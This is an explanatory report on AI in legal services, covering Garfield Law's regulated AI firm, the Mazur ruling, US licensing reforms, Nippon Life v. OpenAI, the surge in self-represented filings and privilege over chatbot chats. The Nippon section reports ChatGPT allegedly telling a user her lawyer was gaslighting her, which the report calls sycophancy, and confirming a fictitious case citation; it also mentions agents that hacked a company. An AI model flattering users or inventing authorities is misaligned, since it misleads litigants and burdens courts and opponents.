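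Garfield's low price also makes up for some loss of quality. For a Channel 4 documentary in 2025, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know who had written which, preferred the trainee's version because it contained more information. She said that a judge "would have to ask quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder said he would still choose the AI, which makes sense because the trainee's bill came to almost a quarter of the debt. The test covered only one claim, and its only assessor may have recognised her own trainee's style.

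Young has named small housing disrepair claims as a possible next area. Such a service would have difficulty helping the tenant with the mouldy flat, because her claim depends on distinguishing *Quick* and relying on *Welsh*, and the SRA has said that Garfield's software will not be able to propose case law. The regulator would have to relax that limit, or a lawyer would have to supply the precedents.

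### What the safeguards catch

Approval took eight months. The SRA wanted assurance that the firm could check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The software is not allowed to propose case law because the SRA considers it a high-risk area for hallucination. The software also needs the client's approval for every step. In the first months, the firm had to supervise claims more closely. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

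The client and the solicitor are likely to notice different mistakes. A client will probably see that a letter ignores a part payment, but not that it applies the wrong time limit. A solicitor should notice the time limit but can't know what the client agreed with the debtor over the phone. The limit on case law would have prevented the invented decisions in *Mata*, but it wouldn't stop a model from misreading a contract or misquoting a statute, as Sullivan & Cromwell's filing did. It also means a lawyer has to think of any precedent that hurts the client's case, because the software won't raise it.

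Law Gazette reports that the SRA imposed the rules on case law and client approval as conditions, but the public register entry shows only standard terms. The entry lists five kinds of reserved legal work that Garfield is licensed to do, including probate, so a client who read only the register wouldn't learn that the firm handles only small debts or that its software has special limits. The entry names Young as head of legal practice and as head of finance and administration. Holding both posts is understandable in a small firm, but it means that the solicitor who decides whether the software is good enough also has a financial interest in its success.

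Young plans to replace full checking with "risk-based sampling" once he is confident in the results. If one document in a hundred contains a serious error, a solicitor who reads 50 at random has about a 60 percent chance of finding no serious errors (0.99^50). Choosing the riskier claims should make errors more likely to be found. Software errors may also be easier to correct than human ones, because finding a fault in one letter can help the firm find the same fault in hundreds of others.

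Most of these measures protect the client rather than the debtor. Young argues that debtors benefit too, because they receive properly presented claims. But nobody contests the facts when a client gets a default judgment, and Worledge and colleagues found that a court in Los Angeles had granted some that it should have refused or reduced. Law firms have told Young that the platform would let them bring more small debt claims, which would make such errors a bigger problem.

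### A trial in Wandsworth

Garfield's first win at trial was for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant who claimed about £7,000 from a hospitality business. The Lawyer Portal (2026) puts the original debt at around £5,000, with interest making up the rest. The case was harder than most claims over unpaid invoices because the business hired solicitors and a barrister and counterclaimed.

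Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reports that Taquidir used Garfield to prepare the letter before the claim, the claim, the response to the counterclaim, a questionnaire about how the case should proceed, four witness statements and the trial bundle. She then decided she didn't want to speak for herself in court. Young asked a set of barristers for names, Taquidir chose Dominic Li, and Garfield instructed him.

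The hearing took place on 14 May 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*. It lasted three hours, and Li presented her case and handled the cross-examination. In June, the judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

In Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*, Young calls this the first trial "ever won by an AI lawyer against human opposition". This overstates the software's role, because it did none of the advocacy. Li said the deciding issues were whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. The result therefore probably depended on which witnesses the judge believed after a human barrister had questioned them.

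It is also unclear how much work lawyers did on the papers. Owens (2026) writes in *A British AI law firm just won a court case* that no human lawyer was involved in preparing them, but Young said in 2025 that a solicitor checked every document. If that was still the practice, a solicitor approved Taquidir's papers too, and nobody has published what the solicitor changed.

The win does show that papers prepared this way can hold up in a contested trial against professional opponents. Li, whom Garfield had instructed, found them "more than sufficient", according to NDTV. Young takes the judge's silence about the AI as a compliment, but judges seldom remark on adequate paperwork, and the court hasn't published the judgment. The claim might also have been strong enough to win with worse papers. Young says Taquidir couldn't have afforded lawyers to prepare the case, and Garfield's fees came to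 about £400. Without Garfield, she might have prepared the case herself or given up, so its biggest contribution may have been helping her to sue at all.

Garfield's overall record would be better evidence. The firm says users have started more than 600 claims and recovered or resolved more than £500,000, or roughly £830 per claim. Those figures don't include how much users were owed or how many claims failed. The number of trials is also bound to be small. If a letter resolves 70 to 80 percent of 600 claims and debtors defend 2 to 5 percent of the rest, they would defend fewer than ten.

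### Mazur: who is conducting the litigation?

Garfield's licence belongs to a company, and the software has no legal status as a lawyer. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised or exempt people. One is the conduct of litigation, which includes starting a court case and taking formal steps in it. Conducting litigation without authority is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Legal advice is not a reserved activity, and work before a case begins generally falls outside the conduct of litigation. A company without a licence could therefore sell software that writes demand letters, but it would need one to issue court claims on its customers' behalf.

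A dispute over another debt raised the question of how much of that work a solicitor may delegate. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys said that two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, owed it more than £50,000. It hired a debt recovery firm, where Peter Middleton, who had no practising certificate, drafted the claim and submitted it through the courts' online system. A solicitor, Robert Ashall, supervised him. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, argued that Middleton was conducting litigation illegally.

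In September 2025 the High Court held that someone like Middleton could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it himself, even under supervision. This threatened the way many firms and law centres worked. Young argued that software can't conduct litigation at all, because it is not a "person" under the Act. On that view, a firm could give software a task that the ruling barred it from giving to an experienced but unauthorised clerk, and Young said that several high-volume firms had approached him for this reason. The law firm CMS saw a risk that software would make decisions reserved for a solicitor.

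The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*. In the statutory phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation", the lead judgment, by Birss (2026), takes "conduct of litigation" to mean the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and "carry on" to mean directing, controlling and being responsible for them. An unauthorised person may therefore perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, provided the solicitor keeps that responsibility and supervises properly.

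The Law Society, which represents solicitors, at first argued that a solicitor must approve the documents in every case before anyone issues the claim. It dropped this argument after the SRA accepted that staff could start simple debt claims without such approval if they followed rigorous instructions, including detailed flow charts. Birss held that supervision should depend on the work. Some tasks need approval in advance, while for routine ones the solicitor may only need to hold regular meetings and check samples of the staff's work.

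This reasoning favours Garfield. If a solicitor may check only a sample of the routine debt claims a clerk prepares, it is hard to see why the Act would forbid doing the same with claims prepared by software. But the appeal concerned human staff, and the court left the details of supervision to regulators. The SRA could reasonably demand more checking of a system that can repeat one mistake across hundreds of claims. The solicitor's responsibility also has to be real. Lady Justice Andrews, agreeing with Birss, wrote that the question is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth" acting on behalf of the authorised one. The body appealing the ruling accepted that a solicitor away for a week could remain responsible for a case, but one on a year's sabbatical could not. A solicitor who lends her name to a system she never examines would look more like the one on sabbatical.

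The ruling gives less help to companies with no solicitor. People may conduct their own cases, but they can't delegate that right to an unauthorised helper. If a company's software filed and served documents for a self-represented litigant, a court would have to decide whether the company had taken responsibility for those steps or had only performed a mechanical task, as a postal worker does when delivering a claim form. DoNotPay would have faced that question if it had offered the same service in England.

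### Arizona and Utah

American states traditionally let only lawyers own law firms. Garfield would have trouble meeting that rule, because it has outside investors and a physicist as co-founder. Arizona dropped the requirement in 2021. It licenses "alternative business structures", which the Arizona Supreme Court (2025) defines as businesses that provide legal services and in which people who are not lawyers have a financial interest or decision-making power. By April 2026, the state had approved more than 150 applications (Washington Times, 2026).

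An AI company can use this route to own a law firm. But the definition concerns ownership and control, so a licence isn't evidence that a firm's software works. The state can attach conditions to individual licences. In June 2026, for example, the committee that reviews applications recommended that one firm's compliance lawyer audit its internal policies twice a year, according to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Administrative Order No. 2026-101* (2026). A similar condition could require an AI-based firm to audit a sample of its output.

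Arizona's experience also shows that licensing protects clients only if regulators enforce the rules. LawSites' *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) reports that a newspaper investigation found only two firms had received mild discipline, while another might lose its licence. Several members of the committee also earned money advising applicants. Chief Justice Ann Timmer defended the programme, saying that any reform has drawbacks as well as benefits.

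In March 2026 Arizona's judicial council voted to require licensed firms to provide legal services themselves, instead of only referring clients elsewhere, and to serve at least some people in the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). Washington has approved its own pilot, while California, Florida, Maryland and Texas have restricted their lawyers' dealings with such firms from other states.

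Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020, a temporary trial of new kinds of legal service. The sandbox can relax the rules on who provides legal help and who owns the firm, so a company can apply to offer help through software. In return, participants report data on their services and complaints, which regulators use to look for harm to consumers. Similar data from Garfield, covering every claim and including the errors its solicitors caught, would be much better evidence about its software than one victory in Wandsworth.

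## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: chatbots as legal advisers to people without a lawyer

People without lawyers ask general-purpose chatbots for legal help, even though these chatbots lack the licence, insurance and accountable solicitors that Garfield Law has. In March 2026 an American insurer, Nippon Life, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had helped a woman challenge a settlement she had signed. The insurer says this was unauthorized practice of law. The case comes as people without lawyers are filing a fast-growing share of federal lawsuits.

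### A question about gaslighting

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from one side, in Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026). Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance through her employer. Nippon paid her benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She hired lawyers, sued, and settled in January 2024. She gave up every claim connected with the policy in return for a payment, and the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

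A year later Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement rested on errors and she wanted to challenge it. He replied that there were no such errors, that she had signed a release, and that nobody could reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her (manipulating her into doubting her own judgment). According to Nippon, ChatGPT answered that he was, and she fired her lawyers.

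She then used ChatGPT to draft a motion under Rule 60(b), which lists the grounds on which a federal court can undo a final judgment. The motion argued that Probst had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she had received the agreement late and only then learned some of its terms. The first argument relied on a part of the rule that covers misconduct by an opposing party, but Probst was her own lawyer. In February 2025 the judge refused to reopen the case, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason".

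Nippon says she filed 21 other motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case. She also added Nippon to a second lawsuit, where she filed 44 motions and similar filings and 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. In one motion, she demanded evidence that Nippon's lawyer had really been hurt in an accident, after the judge had given him more time. In another filing, she cited "Carr v. Gateway", with a page reference that leads to unrelated employment cases. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the citation, it said it knew the case and summarised it, much as it had said "Varghese" was real in *Mata*. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) puts the total at over 60 filings, but the counts in the complaint add up to more than 80.

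Nippon attributes all these papers to ChatGPT, partly because of their style, such as the scales-of-justice icon beside some headings. Style is weak evidence that ChatGPT wrote any particular document. But Dela Torre told the court that ChatGPT was a tool for people like her, so there is little doubt that she used it.

### Three claims and OpenAI's answer

Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order that would stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. It makes three claims:

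- **Interference with a contract.** OpenAI knew about the settlement, through what Dela Torre typed, and intentionally induced her to break it.
- **Abuse of process.** Dela Torre used court papers to harass Nippon, and OpenAI helped her.
- **Unlicensed practice of law.** OpenAI, through ChatGPT, gave her legal advice and drafted her filings.

The order of events weakens the first claim. Dela Torre told Probst that she wanted to challenge the settlement before she showed ChatGPT his reply, and Nippon itself alleges that ChatGPT "encouraged and reinforced" a desire she already had. Nippon argues more persuasively that wanting to reopen a case is very different from filing dozens of motions, and that someone with no legal training and, by her own account, injured hands could not have kept up that pace alone.

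OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to RTÉ, it argued that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it "is not a person" and uses no "degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI also says that a program that predicts likely words cannot know about a contract or intend anyone to break it. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argues that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the software.

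In the same filing, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". Kalish thinks the company wants the benefit of two conflicting positions. They are compatible up to a point, since a legal encyclopaedia is useful but has no intentions. But an encyclopaedia can't respond to a letter from a reader's lawyer by telling her that he is manipulating her, then draft a motion based on her complaint about him.

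Nippon replied that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its product. It argues that the intent lies in how OpenAI trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. But scanning chats for abuse with software doesn't mean that anyone at the company knew about one woman's settlement. Nippon also cites research on AI agents that persist and change their plans, which courts treat as a sign of intent in people. It points to OpenAI's own statement that agents that hacked another company were "hyperfocused" on their goal. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough to show intent and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome.

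Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a product liability case about ChatGPT's design. It argues that OpenAI's statements about passing the bar exam encouraged people to rely on ChatGPT as a lawyer. The complaint mentions the exam score but doesn't allege that it influenced Dela Torre. A claim about design would fit the gaslighting answer better than a claim about intent. That answer looks like sycophancy, a known fault that OpenAI could reduce in training, and a product can be defective even if nobody meant any harm. Nippon makes a similar argument in its reply, but none of its three claims is for a defective product.

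The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish wrote about it.

### Who may practise law

In the early United States, many states let almost anyone act as a lawyer. Kalish cites New Hampshire, which in 1842 extended the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana, whose 1851 constitution extended it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court rejected a court paper signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, explaining that the licensing rule protected the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began to sell legal work, which gave lawyers a commercial reason to want such rules as well.

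Illinois has one statute from each period. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, forbids any "person" from practising law without a licence. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 forbids companies from providing legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 Act the obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon sued only under the Attorney Act. That choice gives OpenAI more room to argue about whether ChatGPT is a person. A judge might answer that the defendant is a company, and companies usually count as persons in law.

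Nippon is also an odd party to bring this claim, because the Illinois court in 1841 wanted to protect people who receive bad legal help. Here that person is Dela Torre, who was Nippon's opponent.

Illinois courts define the practice of law broadly, to include preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" in legal matters. People may do this work for themselves, and publishers may sell books about the law. The usual distinction is between legal information, which anyone may give, and legal advice, which applies the law to a particular person's circumstances. Suppose Dela Torre had asked a chatbot whether she could reopen her case and received one of three invented answers.

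1. "Rule 60(b) lets a federal court reopen a case for six reasons, including new evidence. For three of them, the deadline is one year." This is information. It would be equally true for any reader, and a court's help desk could print it on a leaflet.
2. "You signed a release, and the court dismissed your case with prejudice. Regretting the deal isn't a ground for reopening it, so your lawyer is right and you shouldn't file." This is advice, because it applies the rule to her facts and recommends what to do.
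3. "Here is your motion. I have argued that the late delivery of the agreement counts as new evidence." This goes furthest, since it chooses an argument for her and prepares a court paper.

The second answer would have spared Dela Torre, Nippon and the judge a great deal of trouble, but an unlicensed person could not lawfully give it. The first answer is lawful and might have encouraged her to file. The distinction between information and advice therefore doesn't separate good help from bad. It is also hard to maintain in a conversation, because the natural response to the first answer is "Does that include me?" In England, where legal advice is not a reserved activity, a chatbot could lawfully give the tenant with the mouldy flat the second kind of answer.

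Nobody knows how American courts will apply laws against the unauthorized practice of law to chatbots. Curl and colleagues report that some scholars think AI can't break these laws because it isn't a person, while others compare it to a paper guide to court procedure. But the New York bar has warned that chatbots "hover on the line". Older disputes suggest that providers have reason to worry. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, has faced claims of unauthorized practice in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey since 2011. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to help people answer debt lawsuits using New York's tick-box form, which lists defences such as "laches", an unfair delay by the plaintiff. A federal judge held that the First Amendment protected this help, but an appeals court threw out the ruling because the judge had used the wrong legal test.

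Nippon says OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and argues that the company should have done so sooner. A clause in the terms would do little for someone like Dela Torre unless OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from drafting the motion.

*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes a New York bill from March 2026 that would bar chatbots from impersonating lawyers, even if they tell users that they are chatbots. Bills in Congress would stop them from posing as lawyers, doctors and other licensed professionals, but had made little progress by June. Rules against impersonation might not cover a case like this one, because Nippon doesn't allege that ChatGPT pretended to be a lawyer. Curl and colleagues describe a proposal by Joseph Avery and others that would instead let anyone, including a company with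 an AI system, provide any legal service except representing clients in court, and let people sue over careless work. A court would then ask whether the help was negligent, which seems a more useful question than whether it was information or advice.

### More lawsuits without lawyers

The share of federal civil cases involving a self-represented party barely changed for about twenty years, then rose steeply, according to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026). Their figures exclude cases brought by prisoners.

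| | Average before AI tools | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a self-represented party, share of all | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases with a self-represented party, per year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Court record entries per self-represented case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |

Almost all the growth came from people bringing lawsuits rather than defending them. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level, so there is no clear sign that people are replacing their lawyers with chatbots. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise in self-represented plaintiffs, from 11.33 to 16.94 percent.

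Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, since everyone got access to it at once, leaving no comparison group. But the pattern does point to AI. Self-representation grew most in cases such as civil rights and consumer credit disputes, where much of the work is writing a clear complaint, and hardly at all in patent and securities cases. It exceeded its previous peak in all but six states. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that in social security appeals, where representatives work for capped fees, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer instead fell from 6.4 to 4.0 percent. People seem to go to court alone mainly where they can't get affordable help.

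Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through a commercial AI detector. It flagged only one of the 800 written before ChatGPT, 1 percent of those from 2023, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Kalish cites this study and another as finding AI writing in over 18 percent of self-represented people's filings, although Shah and Levy describe their sample only as federal civil complaints. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that the sample had 200 complaints from each year, which gives the 18 percent a margin of error of about five points.

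If 18 percent of the 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025 began with an AI-written complaint, that would be about 7,500 cases, well short of the increase of 18,280. The rest may come from people who used AI to find a claim or understand the procedure and then wrote the complaint themselves, a use that a detector would miss. Some of the increase may be unrelated to AI.

### What courts and litigants get from it

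Self-represented cases are giving judges more to read. By the spring of 2025, these cases were generating 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI tools, because there were more cases and more activity in each. They were not ending sooner. Opponents also have to pay to defend against them. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, a lawyer at the employers' firm Fisher Phillips says that every litigator in her Denver office has at least one case against a self-represented plaintiff. Sanctions seldom cover opponents' legal costs. When an Oklahoma school worker cited fictitious cases in an AI-assisted motion, the defence asked for $7,000 and the judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026).

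AI can make filings easier for a judge to handle, even as their number grows. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she gets through AI-drafted motions faster than motions people write themselves because she can understand the argument, though she has to watch for invented cases. Litigants who used to mumble when she asked why they needed a piece of evidence now answer confidently because they have rehearsed with a chatbot.

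Another magistrate judge, Allison Goddard in California, sees the harm from chatbot advice during settlement talks. A plaintiff who had slipped in a shop demanded $700,000, far more than the case was worth, and seemed to have got the figure from ChatGPT. Goddard had to explain why the figure was wrong; otherwise the plaintiff might have turned down a fair offer.

So far AI doesn't seem to have improved the chances of winning for people without a lawyer, which were already poor. Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. AI could still help even if the success rate stays the same. If twice as many people sue and the same small fraction win, twice as many people get a remedy, though twice as many lawsuits also fail. The rate could also hide an improvement if AI is helping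 people win with weaker cases than plaintiffs used to bring.

The self-represented Californian who used AI tools to get a $55,000 judgment overturned on appeal shows how they can help. Her task suited the tools, because an appeal mostly concerns errors in an existing record. Dela Torre's lawsuits show the harm that can result when someone has no good claim and the tool's answers don't make that clear. Nobody has followed a representative group of litigants to find out which outcome is more common.

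### The facts a layperson leaves out

Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that high scores on legal tests are a poor guide to how well chatbots serve people without a lawyer. A typical test question contains the relevant facts in a sensible order and little else. Someone with legal training has already decided what matters, a task Lou and Shin consider a large part of a lawyer's job. They therefore treat benchmark scores as an upper bound on performance. The lower bound is how well a model performs when someone with no legal training describes the situation, and it matters more for access to justice.

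Lou and Shin cite studies showing that self-represented litigants bury important facts in long narratives, omit others, and rely on popular misconceptions about law. They also cite research showing that language models do badly with prompts like these. Models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long prompt. In one study, they filled in missing information with an assumption 41 percent of the time. In another, training models to reason made them 24 percent worse on average at declining to answer when they should. If new models improve mainly at answering well-formed questions, lawyers will gain more from them than people without lawyers, and the gap between the two groups could widen.

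To illustrate the point, Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam and either added typing errors or surrounded the legal text with descriptions of beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally did worse, and their ranking changed. This is weak evidence about current systems because the models were old, the sample was small, and few people make a typing error in every second word. The experiment also didn't test the effect of missing facts, which is the most serious problem.

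Unlike a model taking a multiple-choice test, however, a chatbot can ask for missing facts. A fairer measure of the lower bound would give the model a simulated client who knows the facts but volunteers only some of them, and would score the model's questions as well as its final answer. Singapore's SG-LegalClarify comes closer to this by testing whether models recognise that information is missing.

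Dela Torre's case shows a different weakness. She uploaded her lawyer's letter, so ChatGPT had the most important facts, the release and the dismissal. But she asked about her lawyer's motives when she needed to know whether he was right about the law. A good lawyer would have noticed this and answered the legal question.

### Cheaper documents and expensive results

Curl and colleagues doubt that even very capable AI will make it cheaper to get what clients want from the law. They identify three obstacles. The first is regulation, including the uncertainty that LegalZoom and Upsolve faced. The second is that litigation is a contest, so if both sides can produce better work for the same money, each has to produce more of it to keep up. The third is that people still have to judge cases and understand contracts, and they can read only so fast.

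Curl and colleagues' main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, which should have cut costs. But they also multiplied the number of documents, and lawyers wore down their opponents by requesting or handing over huge quantities of them. In a survey of America's largest companies, average annual litigation costs rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. The researchers admit that the evidence doesn't prove digitisation caused the increase.

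Judges' time may be the tightest limit. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel expects AI to increase litigation two- to fivefold. He calculates that giving the federal courts all the money for civil legal aid would expand their capacity by 30 percent at most.

Shah and Levy's figures fit this account so far, since there is more activity in each case and cases don't end any faster. Curl and colleagues point out that the party with higher costs tends to settle on worse terms, which normally hurts an individual facing a company. But Dela Torre could produce a motion for almost nothing, while Nippon says it spent about $300,000 responding. AI can therefore shift bargaining power towards people without money, whether or not their claims have merit.

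A reader commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology called its arms-race conclusion questionable. There is good reason to agree, at least for people who now have no help. More than 70 percent of defendants in American debt cases lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit and responding isn't complicated. A defendant who responds makes the creditor prove the debt, and a creditor who can't do so gains nothing from extra drafting. Curl and colleagues accept that AI could help in such cases and regard regulation as the main obstacle. They also accept that their argument doesn't apply to work with no opponent, such as estate planning, and that AI could lower fees by taking over administrative work. In a 2017 survey, lawyers spent 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on work they could bill.

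### Can the other side read the chats?

People tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a lawyer. Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant in New York, used Anthropic's Claude to work through the facts and law of his case after receiving a grand jury subpoena. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026) that prosecutors could read the documents.

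Heppner relied on two protections. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that it did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer, and because users can't reasonably expect confidentiality from a company that may disclose their data. The work product doctrine protects material that people prepare for litigation. Rakoff found that it did not apply either. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) notes that Heppner's lawyers had conceded that they did not direct him to use Claude. Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) explains that it made no difference that some of what he typed came from his lawyers, or that he later gave them the results.

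Other courts have protected the AI conversations of people without a lawyer. On the same day as one of Rakoff's rulings, a federal court in Michigan held that a self-represented woman's conversations with ChatGPT were work product. Braswell reached a similar result in March, writing that data collection by AI companies "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy". These decisions conflict with Rakoff's on confidentiality, but the outcomes are easier to reconcile because Heppner had lawyers who could have directed the work. A self-represented litigant does that work herself, so it has a stronger claim to the protection a lawyer's notes would receive.

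Someone who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot without telling the lawyer is in the weakest position. Dela Torre was in this position when she uploaded Probst's letter. Under Rakoff's reasoning, her questions to ChatGPT would not be privileged, and an opponent could argue that sharing the letter also gave up the confidentiality of her lawyer's advice.
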